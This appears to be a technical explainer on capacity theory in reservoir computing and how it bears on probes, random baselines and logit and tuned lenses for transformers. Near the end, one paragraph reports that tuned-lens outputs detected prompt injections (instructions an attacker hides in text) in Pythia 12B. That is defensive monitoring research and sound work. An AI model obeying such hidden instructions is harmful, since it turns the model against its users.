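Memory capacity can fall for two reasons, and a low value alone is not enough to distinguish them. At moderate input scales, the capacity lost from recall may shift to nonlinear functions, so the total stays at $N$. In the fully saturated network, however, all units are identical except for sign. Only one state variable is linearly independent, so the total capacity is also 1 and nonlinear functions gain none.

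Ballarin and colleagues conclude that the existing definition of memory capacity "has no practical value". They have a strong argument against using memory capacity to rank network designs, since the ranking could change with the input scale. Their argument is weaker when the measure is used only to describe one network driven by one kind of input, and they allow that it may offer some insight there.

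### Published estimates that contradicted the theory

Another problem with ranking linear networks by memory capacity is that nearly all of them have the same capacity. Many studies nevertheless reported differences between linear designs and recommended the ones that scored best. *Memory of Recurrent Networks*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers, traced these differences to numerical errors. It rejects, among others, the claim that sparse connections maximise memory.

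Some estimates were too high because limited data biases them upward. In a network of 100 units, even 10,000 samples leave an excess of about 0.01 per lag, so adding up 500 lags gives a memory capacity of about 105, above the theoretical limit of 100. Ramachandran and Massar point out that when there are no more samples than state variables, a regression can normally fit any target perfectly, so every measured capacity is 1.

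Other errors made the estimates too low. They come from inverting the covariance matrix $\Gamma$ when the state varies far less in some directions than in others. For example, in a ring of 100 units that passes each input from unit to unit and multiplies it by 0.9 at every step, the variance of the last unit is less than a billionth of the variance of the first. In theory, this difference in variance doesn't affect the capacity, which is within a billionth of 1 at each of the first 100 lags.

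Standard computer arithmetic has a relative precision of about $2 \times 10^{-16}$, which is enough for this ring. In most random networks, the new direction that each additional lag contributes shrinks much faster, so many directions fall below this precision and the software treats them as zero. Rings and similar designs appeared to have better memory than random networks only because they were less vulnerable to rounding.

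*Memory of Recurrent Networks* avoids the inversion by computing the capacities from a singular value decomposition, which separates the directions of the state from their sizes. This gives the full memory capacity that the theory predicts. The lower estimates understate the theoretical capacity, but they reflect a real limit, because an ordinary regression on the same computer would also fail to recover those old inputs.

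### Nonlinear functions in weak directions

Nonlinear functions of the input can also occupy directions in which the state hardly varies. Abdalla and Rontani (2026), in *Organization of computation in reservoir computing*, measured how common this is. They divided a reservoir's state into modes, which are uncorrelated weighted sums of its state variables, and ordered them from highest to lowest energy (mean squared size). For each target, they calculated how much of the capacity came from each mode and weighted that amount by the mode's share of the total energy.

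They did this for 10,000 random tanh networks of 50 units, with a range of input scales and spectral radii. The next table groups the targets by degree. Past inputs have degree 1, squares and products of two inputs have degree 2, and so on.

| Degree of target | Average share of capacity | Average share of energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.8% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 36% | 0.23% |
| 3 | 35% | 0.15% |
| 4 | 8.4% | 0.07% |
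| 5 | 2.3% | 0.07% |

Linear memory accounted for almost all of the energy (at least 94.7% in each of the 10,000 networks) but less than a fifth of the capacity. The energy shares add up to slightly more than 100% because the data are finite. Looking only at the strongest modes would suggest that these networks do little more than store their inputs, while the capacities alone would suggest that they mostly compute nonlinear functions.

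Without noise, a regression still recovers functions from such weak modes, because the readout can compensate for a small signal with a large weight. Rescaling a mode, like rescaling a single state variable, therefore does not change any capacity.

Suppose a state has two variables, $x_1 = u$ and $x_2 = u + 0.01\,uv$, where $u$ and $v$ are again independent, evenly balanced signs. The product $uv$ accounts for only 0.005% of the total variance. But $100(x_2 - x_1)$ equals $uv$ exactly, so the capacity for the product is 1, the same as for $u$.

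Not all reservoirs behave like tanh networks in this respect. When Abdalla and Rontani replaced tanh with $\sin^2$, targets of degree 2 had a smaller share of the capacity, 24%, but a far larger share of the energy, 21%. In their tanh networks, larger inputs moved nonlinear functions into stronger modes, where noise affected them less.

### The effect of noise

Suppose we add independent noise with standard deviation $s$ to each variable in the two-variable example. The readout for the product multiplies the difference between the variables by 100, which also multiplies the noise by 100. The best readout therefore has smaller weights and a larger error. The capacity formula gives the following values.

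| Noise $s$ | Capacity for $u$ | Capacity for $uv$ | Capacity for functions involving the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 1.00 | 2 |

Noise 1% the size of $u$ removes two thirds of the capacity for the product but barely affects recall of $u$. Abdalla and Rontani found a similar pattern in their reservoirs. When the signal had 1,000 times the power of the noise, the functions of degree 1 to 3 could be distinguished from the noise. When it had only twice the power, most of the functions of degree 2 and higher could not.

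Ramachandran and Massar prove that if noise affects any of the state variables, the capacities for functions of the input always add up to less than the number of variables. The exact total depends on the ratio of noise to signal in each direction. Kotoku, Martínez-Peña and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing the information processing capacity of physical systems from noisy observations*, derive it as

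$$\sum_k \frac{1}{1 + q_k},$$

where $q_k$ is the ratio of noise variance to signal variance in direction $k$, after a change of coordinates that makes the directions independent. A direction with a ratio of 0.01 contributes 0.99, one with equal noise and signal contributes a half, and one with a ratio of 100 contributes about 0.01.

The remainder is capacity for functions that involve the noise, which Polloreno calls innovation capacity. The idea is to treat the noise as a second input that nobody records. The complete set of targets then also includes functions of the noise alone and the parts of mixed functions, such as the product of noise and input, that are uncorrelated with every function of the input alone. The capacity theorem applies to the enlarged set and gives

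$$C_{\text{input}} + C_{\text{innovation}} = \mathrm{rank}(\Gamma).$$

An experimenter can separate the two parts by running the same input many times. The average state across runs depends only on the input, and the deviations from that average contain the innovations. Polloreno simulated an electrical circuit in which the noise grew with temperature. As the circuit warmed, capacity moved from functions of the input to functions involving the noise, while the sum stayed constant. The identity also means that the number of independent directions in a system's activity can greatly overstate how much the system computes from its input. In Polloreno's example, the number of readout signals from a noisy reservoir grows exponentially with the reservoir's size, while its capacity for functions of the input grows only polynomially.

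Noise can raise the capacity for some targets, depending on where it enters the system. Ramachandran and Massar show that every nonzero capacity falls when noise is added to the state variables and affects all directions. But noise that enters before a nonlinear step can change which function the system computes. Kotoku and colleagues give the example of a single state variable $(5u^3 - 3u)/2$, where $u$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1. This function is uncorrelated with $u$, so the capacity for $u$ is 0. If noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to the input before the system computes the state, the state averaged over the noise gains a term $7.5\,\sigma^2 u$. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the capacity for $u$ rises to about 0.16, while the capacity for the original cubic function falls from 1 to 0.02.

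Noise also affects the input scale at which a network starts to compute nonlinear functions. Matsumura and Haga found that the threshold for XOR was proportional to the cube root of the noise level, so a thousandfold reduction in noise lowered it tenfold. They take this as evidence that the threshold is not explained by the overall signal-to-noise ratio, which would make it proportional to the noise itself. The cube root may come from tanh, whose first nonlinear term is a cube. Cubing a sum of two inputs produces their product. This term grows with the cube of the input scale, so it rises above the noise once the input scale exceeds roughly the cube root of the noise. At somewhat smaller scales, the inputs are still far above the noise, so the network can recall them but cannot compute XOR.

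### Regularisation and rounding act like noise

Most people who fit a readout to real data use ridge regression, which penalises large weights by minimising the mean squared error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights. This changes the best weights from $\Gamma^{-1} r$ to $(\Gamma + \lambda I)^{-1} r$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Independent noise with variance $\lambda$ in every state variable would change $\Gamma$ in the same way, so a ridge penalty makes the readout behave as if the state were noisy.

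In the two-variable example without noise, a ridge penalty of just 0.0001 reduces the prediction for the product from $uv$ to about $uv/3$, lowering its $R^2$ from 1 to 0.56, but hardly changes the prediction for $u$. In Matsumura and Haga's networks, a ridge penalty shifted the XOR threshold in the same way as noise with a standard deviation proportional to the square root of the penalty. Rounding had a similar effect. Without noise or a penalty, the networks still needed a minimum input scale to compute XOR, and this minimum fell when the calculations used more digits.

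A low decoding score can therefore mean that the state lacks a function, or that it carries the function too weakly to be recovered given the noise, penalty or precision. When noise is the possible cause, repeated measurements can help distinguish these cases. Kotoku and colleagues propose a method that does not need repeats. Noise that is independent of the input does not change the covariances between the state and functions of the input, so the method uses these covariances to reconstruct what $\Gamma$ would be without noise. In simulations, the method estimated the noise-free capacities more accurately than averaging over repeated runs with the same total number of measurements.

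A high score is also ambiguous, because it may come from a direction so weak that later parts of the system barely respond to it. The same concern applies to probes of language models.

Anyone who reports a decoding score should therefore give the input distribution, the scale of the inputs, the noise level or numerical precision, and the strength of the penalty. They should also give the scale of the state variables, because a readout can produce the same output from a larger state with smaller weights, which incur a smaller penalty. If the hidden states at one layer are ten times as large as those at another but otherwise identical, the same ridge penalty is effectively 100 times weaker at the layer with the larger states. A readout could then score higher there even though both layers represent the same functions of the input.

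## Which reservoir results hold for the layers of a transformer

The main theorems of reservoir computing assume independent inputs, a single state with fading memory, and one update rule that repeats at every time step. A transformer processing English text meets none of these conditions. The limit on total capacity still holds for each layer, because a newer version of the theorem does not require these conditions, but most of the results on memory do not carry over.

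### Capacity without memory

Ramachandran and Massar proved the newer version in May 2026 for systems without memory, a class that includes feedforward networks. The state of such a system depends only on its input $u$. Its capacities over a complete set of uncorrelated targets again add up to the number of linearly independent state variables. The proof uses the same projection argument but averages over inputs instead of time. The result no longer requires fading memory, because earlier states have no influence on the current one.

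For a transformer, let $u$ be a whole text, and let the readout receive the hidden state at one layer and at the text's last position. The words in a text may depend on each other in any way, because the theorem only requires a probability distribution over whole texts. The text determines the hidden state, apart from small numerical differences between runs, even when the model generates the text by sampling, since each sampled token becomes part of the text. A hidden state with 4,096 linearly independent entries therefore has a total capacity of exactly 4,096, whatever the weights are.

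### The assumptions one by one

| Reservoir theory | Transformer | What happens to the capacity results |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, usually random weights | Trained weights | The limit holds, but training changes how the total divides among targets |
| Independent inputs | Natural language | The limit holds for targets that are uncorrelated over real texts, but not for a sum over past tokens |
| One state that carries all memory | One hidden state per position | The limit applies to each position separately |
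| One repeated update | A different function at each layer | The limit applies to each layer separately, and results about recall over time have no counterpart in depth |

The proof still holds when the weights are trained, because it doesn't depend on how the state variables were produced. Gonon, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2020) make the same point about their bounds on memory in *Memory and forecasting capacities of nonlinear recurrent networks*.

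Training changes which functions get the capacity, and this can matter far more than the total. In *Reservoir Computing as a Language Model*, Köster and Uchida (2025) trained reservoirs and transformers to predict the next character in Shakespeare, with up to about 155,000 trained parameters each. The reservoirs had 250 to 2,600 units. The transformer's hidden states had only 16 entries, so its final readout had a total capacity of at most 16. The best transformer still reached a test loss of 1.67, compared with 2.01 for the best reservoir. This is like choosing among 5.3 equally likely characters instead of 7.5. A third design, which used a small trained network to adapt the readout weights to the reservoir's current state, reached 1.73 with at most 160 units. Its readout is not linear, so the theorem does not limit what it can recover.

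Natural language causes more trouble. When inputs are correlated, a sum of capacities over past inputs counts the same ability many times. Suppose a state consists only of the current input, and the correlation between inputs $\tau$ steps apart is $0.9^\tau$. The capacity for the input $\tau$ steps ago is then $0.81^\tau$, and the sum over all lags is about 5.3, even though the state has a single variable and stores nothing from the past. Gonon and colleagues prove a looser bound for this situation,

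$$\mathrm{MC} \le N\Big(1 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{\infty} |\rho_j|\Big),$$

where $\rho_j$ is the correlation between inputs $j$ steps apart. With independent inputs, it reduces to Jaeger's limit of $N$. In the example it gives 19, far above the true value of 5.3.

The limit of $N$ holds again if the targets are uncorrelated over the texts. Such targets always exist, but the usual products of Legendre polynomials don't qualify, because they require independent inputs. Benavoli and colleagues list an unknown input distribution as one of the obstacles to measuring capacity. For a finite set of labels, a researcher can subtract from each label whatever the previous ones predict linearly. This makes the labels uncorrelated but harder to interpret. For example, "positive sentiment" might become "positive sentiment beyond what the topic predicts".

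The third difference is that a transformer keeps a hidden state for every position. With 4,096 entries per position, a text of 100 tokens has 409,600 values at each layer, and a readout at the last position reads only one hundredth of them. A function that this readout cannot recover may be available at another position, so the limit for one hidden state does not apply to the information the model stores across all positions.

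Depth also differs from time because a reservoir applies the same rule at every step and receives a new input each time, whereas a transformer's layers apply different functions and receive no new text. Results that depend on repeatedly multiplying by the same matrix, such as the conditions on its eigenvalues, do not apply to a stack of different layers. *A Unifying Framework for Information Processing in Stochastically Driven Dynamical Systems* (Kubota, Takahashi and Nakajima, 2019) extended capacity to systems whose rule changes over time by using targets that depend on time as well as on the inputs. For a transformer, it is simpler to treat each layer as a separate system whose input is the whole text.

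That approach measures everything the network has done up to a layer, without separating out the layer's own contribution. Schulte to Brinke and colleagues offer a method for studying one part of a larger system, such as one region in a model of the brain. They treat the signals entering that part as inputs that the rest of the system has already encoded, and then remove the effect of that encoding. This gives a lower bound on the part's own processing.

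### What a layer can change

A linear step cannot raise the total capacity or the capacity for any single target, because it produces only weighted sums of the old entries. The result for total capacity follows from the projection proof and is the first part of the bottleneck theorem in *A hidden bottleneck in classical and quantum linear reservoir computing*. If the step has an inverse, all capacities stay the same.

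The theorem's second part covers linear reservoirs with memory whose inputs an earlier step has processed one at a time. The reservoir's state is a sum of terms that each depend on one past input. When the inputs are independent, only the term for a given delay helps recover functions of the input at that delay, and the combined capacity for those functions cannot exceed what the earlier step provided. The total across delays can still be large, which is why the paper calls the bottleneck hidden. If the earlier step passes the input on unchanged, ten units can recover ten past inputs, for a total capacity of 10. But they recover none of the variance of a product of two inputs, or of the square of an input drawn uniformly between −1 and 1.

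Attention would work in much the same way if its mixing weights were fixed. Each position would receive a sum of terms from other positions, so it could access their contents but not products of them. Across all positions, fixed attention would be a single linear map and could not raise the layer's total capacity. Real attention computes its weights from the hidden states, so it is nonlinear and can form such products.

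A nonlinear layer can raise the total capacity if the hidden state has unused directions. For the independent, evenly balanced signs $u$ and $v$, adding $uv$ as a third entry raised the total from 2 to 3. Once every direction is in use, any gain in capacity for one function requires an equal loss elsewhere. For example, if the hidden state is $(u, v)$ and a layer adds $c \cdot uv$ to its first entry, the state becomes $(u + c\,uv,\ v)$. The capacity for $uv$ rises from 0 to $c^2/(1+c^2)$, the capacity for $u$ falls from 1 to $1/(1+c^2)$, and the capacity for $v$ stays at 1, so the total is still 2.

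| $c$ | Capacity for $u$ | Capacity for $v$ | Capacity for $uv$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 2 |

At $c = 3$, a linear readout recovers only a tenth of the variance of $u$. The state still determines $u$ exactly, because its first entry equals $u(1 + 3v)$ and dividing by $1 + 3v$ gives $u$. When a probe's accuracy falls from one layer to the next, the later layer may have kept the information but made it harder to recover linearly.

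There appears to be no published layer-by-layer measurement of total capacity in a large language model. In exact arithmetic such a measurement would be uninformative, since the total equals the number of linearly independent entries. It would be more useful to know how the total divides among different kinds of functions at each layer, or how much of it remains at limited precision. Benavoli and colleagues have a method that computes the total without listing the targets one by one, but they tested it on an echo state network and a chain of quantum spins.

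The closest measurement for a language model is of entropy, which measures how varied the hidden states are. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimated it for each layer of Llama 3.2-1B, using 262,144 sentences. Within each layer, entropy increased with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off. At a given position, it was higher in deeper layers. This suggests that deeper layers gather information from more of the text, but entropy does not measure which functions a linear readout can recover.

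### How many probes can succeed

The limit on total capacity restricts how well a linear readout can recover many targets on average. If someone chooses 100,000 uncorrelated targets and reads them from a hidden state with 4,096 entries, the average capacity is at most

$$\frac{4{,}096}{100{,}000} \approx 0.041.$$

More than 4,096 probes can still succeed, partly because the labels that interest researchers are often correlated. If 1,000 labels each have a correlation of 0.9 with the same direction in the hidden state, as might happen with many closely related topics, the readout recovers 81% of the variance of each label. The capacities then sum to 810, all from one dimension. For correlated targets, the limit becomes the number of linearly independent entries multiplied by the largest eigenvalue of the targets' correlation matrix. This eigenvalue is 1 for uncorrelated targets and at least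 810 here.

A probe can also classify a rare feature well while recovering very little variance. Suppose a probe's scores follow bell curves of equal width for texts with and without the feature, and texts with it score three standard deviations higher on average. A random text with the feature then outscores a random text without it 98% of the time, however rare the feature is. This probability is the AUROC, a common measure of classifiers for which guessing gives 0.5. The recovered variance, by contrast, depends on the share $p$ of texts that have the feature:

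$$R^2 = \frac{9p(1-p)}{1 + 9p(1-p)}.$$

| Share of texts with the feature | AUROC | $R^2$ | Uncorrelated features that 4,096 dimensions would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.98 | 0.69 | 5,900 |
| 10% | 0.98 | 0.45 | 9,200 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.08 | 50,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.98 | 0.009 | 460,000 |

The last column is 4,096 divided by $R^2$. This is the upper limit the theorem allows, and real networks may not reach it. An AUROC of 0.98 can also make a probe for a rare feature look better than it is. In the bottom row, a threshold that catches half the texts with the feature would flag nearly three times as many texts without the feature as with it.

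Researchers often build a separate, balanced dataset for each probe. On a balanced dataset, the probe in the bottom row would have an $R^2$ of 0.69. The theorem applies to capacities under one distribution of inputs, so it does not bound a sum of scores from different datasets.

### Untrained networks as a baseline

An untrained transformer with a fitted probe is a form of reservoir computing, because the network is random and fixed and only the readout is trained. If its hidden states have as many linearly independent entries as those of the trained model, the two have the same total capacity on any given set of texts. Training can then raise the capacity for some targets only by lowering it for others. We should expect an untrained network to do well on some probes, especially when the target is close to something in the input. A high score may therefore come from the input or from fitting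 the probe, rather than from anything the network learned.

Two papers from 2019 made these concerns prominent. John Wieting and Douwe Kiela passed trained word vectors through random networks, some of them echo state networks, to represent sentences. Trained sentence encoders performed only slightly better. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks, which assign a random label to each word in the vocabulary and train a probe to predict it. The network cannot have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them itself. Hewitt and Liang therefore judged probes by how much more accurate they were on the real task than on the control task.

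*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison with random networks into a statistical test. Its title refers to a brain-imaging experiment in which a standard analysis detected responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The test fits the same probe to the trained network and to 100 copies with random weights, and counts how often a random copy scores at least as high as the trained network.

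The first experiment used BERT, a transformer from 2018, and probed each layer for whether a film review was positive. Every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none differed significantly from the random copies, although later layers tended towards a larger advantage. A larger sample might have revealed a difference, since each probe had only about 900 training sentences for 768 weights. In a second experiment, on parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. The other layers still carry this information, since much of it is already linearly readable from the token embeddings and remains so after random layers.

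The third experiment kept the trained embeddings of Pythia-160m, a small language model, and randomised only the layers above them. A linear probe then predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. On the embeddings alone, its $R^2$ was about 0.45. After all the random layers, it fell to about 0.38. With the trained layers, it was slightly higher than with the random ones, and clearly higher by the end. Most of what the probe recovered was therefore already in the embeddings. Someone who compared the probe only with guessing would have attributed all of it to the network's computation.

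"Random baseline" also means different things across the three experiments. Randomising the whole network tests what all of the training contributed, while keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the rest tests what training the layers contributed. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) probes for who did what to whom in a sentence, and uses a more demanding baseline in which the layers stay random but the token embeddings are trained on the task. The paper calls information decodable if a probe can recover it, and emergent only if the pretrained network beats this baseline.

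A control task with random labels cannot replace an untrained network as a baseline. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) studied 105 runs of an AI agent on customer-service tasks, using probes to predict whether one of the agent's actions depended on another. On a version of Qwen3-32B with random weights, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.755, well above the results for random labels, so the untrained network passed the control task. But using only five numbers that describe the positions of the two actions gave 0.792. The agent usually looked up the user, then the order, and then changed or cancelled it, so position alone predicted dependence well. Adding the untrained network's hidden states to these five numbers lowered the score to 0.738.

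Baselines that use only the text can be just as revealing. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested probes on five models, and they always outperformed probes with shuffled labels, which stayed near chance. At most layers in three of the models, they also outperformed a classifier that used only word frequencies in the text, but they did not do so consistently in the other two.

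Untrained networks do much worse when the readout may use only a few entries of the hidden state. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for features in individual entries and small groups of them. Average scores were 0.76 to 0.84 in the trained versions of Qwen 3.5-4B, Gemma 3-4B and Mistral 7B, and 0.60 to 0.68 in random versions. Of 175 features, the method found none in the random Qwen and Gemma models and 11 in the random Mistral model. The paper attributes the remaining signal to similarities between input embeddings that survive random projections. A probe that can weight thousands of entries can exploit such similarities in many more ways, which may explain why random networks look better in ordinary probing experiments.

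Locating a computation requires a score for each layer, because an average over layers can hide where the signal is strongest. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) used probes to detect whether the six-layer model Pythia-70M had memorised a text. Averaged over layers, the effect in an untrained copy was about three fifths of the effect in the trained model (0.188 compared with 0.323). But the untrained copy's effect was largest after the first layer, at 0.327, and had disappeared by the sixth. The trained model's effect peaked at 0.643 after the fourth layer and was still 0.241 after the sixth. The experiment used only seven memorised sequences, so the exact values are uncertain.

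## The logit lens and the tuned lens

A lens turns the hidden state of any layer into scores for every token in the vocabulary, the same format as the model's output, whereas a probe predicts one chosen label. The logit lens does this with the model's own unembedding and needs no fitting. The tuned lens adds a linear map that researchers fit separately for each layer.

### The unembedding applied early

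The logit lens comes from a 2020 blog post, *interpreting GPT*, by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. The largest GPT-2 model has 48 layers, and its unembedding matrix turns the 1,600 entries of the last hidden state into scores for 50,257 tokens. nostalgebraist applied the same matrix to the hidden states of earlier layers. In the first layers, the top-ranked tokens were sometimes nonsense and sometimes plausible words of the right kind. In deeper layers, the scores moved towards the final ones and often came close long before the last layer. For example, after "aut", the early layers gave "oreceptor" and later layers gave "oregressive", which was how the text continued.

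To derive the lens, let $F_k$ be the update that layer $k$ adds to the residual stream. In a model with $L$ layers, the last hidden state is

$$h_L = h_\ell + F_{\ell+1} + F_{\ell+2} + \dots + F_L,$$

and the model's scores are $W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_L)$, where $W_U$ is the unembedding and Norm is the final layer normalisation. Setting every update after layer $\ell$ to zero leaves

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell).$$

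This is the output the model would give without the layers after $\ell$. Transformers tolerate losing a single layer surprisingly well. When Belrose and colleagues removed the layers of Pythia 6.9B one at a time, only removing the first did serious damage. But the logit lens removes many layers at once, and their small updates can add up to a large one.

nostalgebraist gives two reasons why the method can work at all. Each layer adds to its input, so the coordinates stay the same unless training finds a reason to change them. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. Neither reason guarantees success. A model could rotate its hidden states differently at each layer and still perform the same computation, but the unembedding would then produce nonsense everywhere except at the end.

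### Correcting for drift between layers

Suppose the sign $s$ decides whether a model answers "yes" or "no". At layer 10 the hidden state is $(s, 0)$, and a later layer changes it to $(0, s)$. Only the second entry affects the difference between the two tokens' scores in the unembedding, so the logit lens gives "yes" and "no" equal scores at layer 10, even though a linear readout could recover $s$ perfectly. Rotating the layer-10 hidden state from $(s, 0)$ to $(0, s)$ before applying the unembedding lets the scores reflect $s$.

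Belrose and colleagues found evidence of such drift by comparing the covariance matrices of hidden states at different layers. In Pythia 12B, two entries with very large variance appear at layer 4 and dominate the comparison. With these removed, the matrices became steadily less similar as the distance between layers grew. The covariance often changed sharply at the last layer, the only one whose hidden states the unembedding normally receives.

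The logit lens has a further problem if the later updates are not zero on average. The network may depend on later layers always adding roughly the same vector, which the logit lens leaves out. The tuned lens corrects for both problems:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

The vector $b_\ell$ can supply the average of the later updates, and the matrix $A_\ell$ can undo a change of coordinates. The logit lens treats the sum of the later updates as zero, while the tuned lens estimates it from the current hidden state as $(A_\ell - I)h_\ell + b_\ell$.

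Fitting leaves the model and its unembedding unchanged. It chooses $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise the average KL divergence between the model's final probabilities $p$ and the lens's probabilities $q_\ell$,

$$E\Big[\sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q_\ell(v)}\Big],$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. The actual next token doesn't appear in this loss, so the target is the model's output even when that output is wrong. Belrose and colleagues used 250 training steps of 262,144 tokens each, and fitted a full set of lenses in under an hour on eight graphics processors. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) used the same recipe on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to look for intermediate answers in two-step questions.

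### A fixed readout and a fitted readout

In reservoir terms, the hidden state at a layer is the state of the system, and a lens is a set of readouts, one for each token in the vocabulary. The normalisation step makes these readouts slightly nonlinear. The logit lens uses fixed weights that the model learned for its final layer, while the tuned lens is fitted to match the model's final output.

The tuned lens keeps the model's unembedding, so it has far fewer weights to fit than a readout that learns a new one. For the largest GPT-2 model, $A_\ell$ has 2.6 million weights, while a new unembedding would have 80 million. This restriction does little harm, because the final scores the lens has to match also come from multiplying 1,600 numbers by the same unembedding. Belrose and colleagues found that new unembeddings took much more training and often gave worse predictions.

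A fixed readout can't do better than the best linear one, so a failure of the logit lens is weak evidence about what is linearly decodable. Kongmanee (2025) makes the same point in *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers*. A success with the logit lens is more informative than a success with a trained probe in one respect, because nobody fitted the lens's weights to the task, so they cannot have memorised its labels. The answer must already lie in the direction that the unembedding reads.

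Whatever lies in that direction has a good chance of reaching the output. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) tested this on Gemma-3-4B-it, which has 34 layers, by scaling a word's row of the unembedding to the length of the hidden state and adding it at the last position. From somewhere between layers 6 and 8 onwards, depending on the task, this made the word the model's top prediction in at least 90% of cases, compared with at most 4% for random directions. But these additions were large, and later layers may cancel a weaker signal. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that a token that ranks first at layer 10 may no longer rank first at the final layer.

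When the tuned lens succeeds, a linear readout can predict the final output from the hidden state on texts like those used for fitting, but the network may not have computed the output yet. In the model from the first section, two signs reach the last position at layer 5, their product appears there at layer 20, and the product is written along the unembedding's direction at layer 30. The table shows how often each lens would pick the correct one of two answer tokens, with ties broken at random.

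| Layers | Logit lens | Tuned lens, signs evenly balanced | Tuned lens, each sign +1 in 90% of texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 50% | 50% | 82% |
| 5 to 19 | 50% | 50% | 99% |
| 20 to 29 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 onwards | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With balanced signs, the tuned lens first recovers the answer at layer 20, as soon as the network has computed the product. With unbalanced signs, it is right 99% of the time from layer 5, because it can answer +1 when both signs are +1 and −1 otherwise, which is wrong only for the 1% of texts where both signs are −1. Before layer 5, it is right 82% of the time by always giving the more common answer. Fitting the tuned lens to the final output can also make it produce the final answer instead of intermediate results.

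A failure of the tuned lens is stronger evidence than a failure of the logit lens, but it has several possible causes. As with any linear readout, the information may be in a nonlinear form or still at other positions. The fit may also have missed a weak direction. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* describes a version that adds a fitted linear correction to the hidden state and penalises large weights in that correction during training. The penalty pulls the tuned lens towards the logit lens and, as in ridge regression on a reservoir, makes weakly represented quantities harder to recover.

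### The evidence from 2023

The logit lens worked reasonably well on GPT-2 but failed on several later models. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues found no interpretable predictions before layer 21, even with a modified version that kept the model's last layer. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM 560M and OPT 125M, the top-ranked token was often the input token.

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) offer one possible explanation in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, where they applied both lenses to the layers of two modern recurrent designs, Mamba and RWKV. Mamba uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a hidden state that has changed little since the embedding decodes to the input token. But sharing the matrix is not enough to cause this, because GPT-2 shares it too, and nostalgebraist found that its early layers almost never decoded to the input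 token.

The logit lens can consistently favour some tokens over others, even where its predictions look sensible. To measure this bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over a large body of text, for both the lens and the final output, and took the KL divergence between the two averages. The divergence was 4 to 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. So for a token drawn from the model's average output, the lens's average probability was typically 16 to 32 times too low. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differed by only 0.0068 bits.

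The bias complicates interpreting the sequence of lens outputs as a belief that the model updates layer by layer. A rational belief doesn't change in a predictable direction, but an observer who knows the logit lens's bias can predict which tokens will gain probability in later layers.

The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens, and it had lower perplexity in every model family tested. A perplexity of N means that predicting the next token is as hard as choosing among N equally likely tokens. Paulo and colleagues found the same advantage at every layer of the recurrent models. Lower bias is partly built into the method, because a readout fitted to the final output will tend to match its average. Lower perplexity on new text is more informative, because the lens has to distinguish one context from another to achieve it.

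If the tuned lens works by correcting drift, a lens fitted at one layer should do worse at layers with different coordinates. Belrose and colleagues tested this on Pythia 12B by applying each lens at every other layer and measuring how much the loss increased. The increase was usually small for nearby layers. It had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the similarity between the two layers' hidden-state covariance matrices, so lenses tended to transfer worse between layers whose hidden states had drifted further apart. Lenses also transferred between related models. Those fitted to LLaMA 13B worked about as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, as lenses fitted to Vicuna itself.

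### Whether the model depends on the same directions

A fitted readout could predict the output from directions that the model doesn't use. To test for this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the direction in the hidden state whose removal changed the tuned lens's output most. They removed a direction by replacing the component along it with that component's average. They then repeated the search among directions perpendicular to those already found. Finally, they removed each direction during a run of the model and measured the change in the final output.

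At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens and a small one on the model. The model was more sensitive overall, and even directions that hardly affected the lens had some effect on the model's output. This is good evidence that the lens does not depend on irrelevant correlations at that layer. But layer 18 is late in a 24-layer network, and the result does not rule out the problem in earlier layers, where the lens has more computation to approximate.

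The two outputs can also change by the same amount but favour different tokens. In a second test, on Pythia 160M, the researchers replaced the hidden state's components along the ten most influential directions with those from another text, then checked whether the probabilities from the lens and the model shifted in the same way. Agreement increased with depth and was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer.

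Belrose and colleagues used the sequence of tuned-lens outputs to detect prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a text. On Pythia 12B, detection was perfect or nearly perfect for five of nine tasks, and the logit lens did worse on most. But a standard method that measured how unusual the hidden state was at a single middle layer did just as well on those five tasks. The results therefore show that the attack leaves a clear trace in the hidden states, but they don't show that a lens is necessary to find it.

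### Swapping readouts between stages of training

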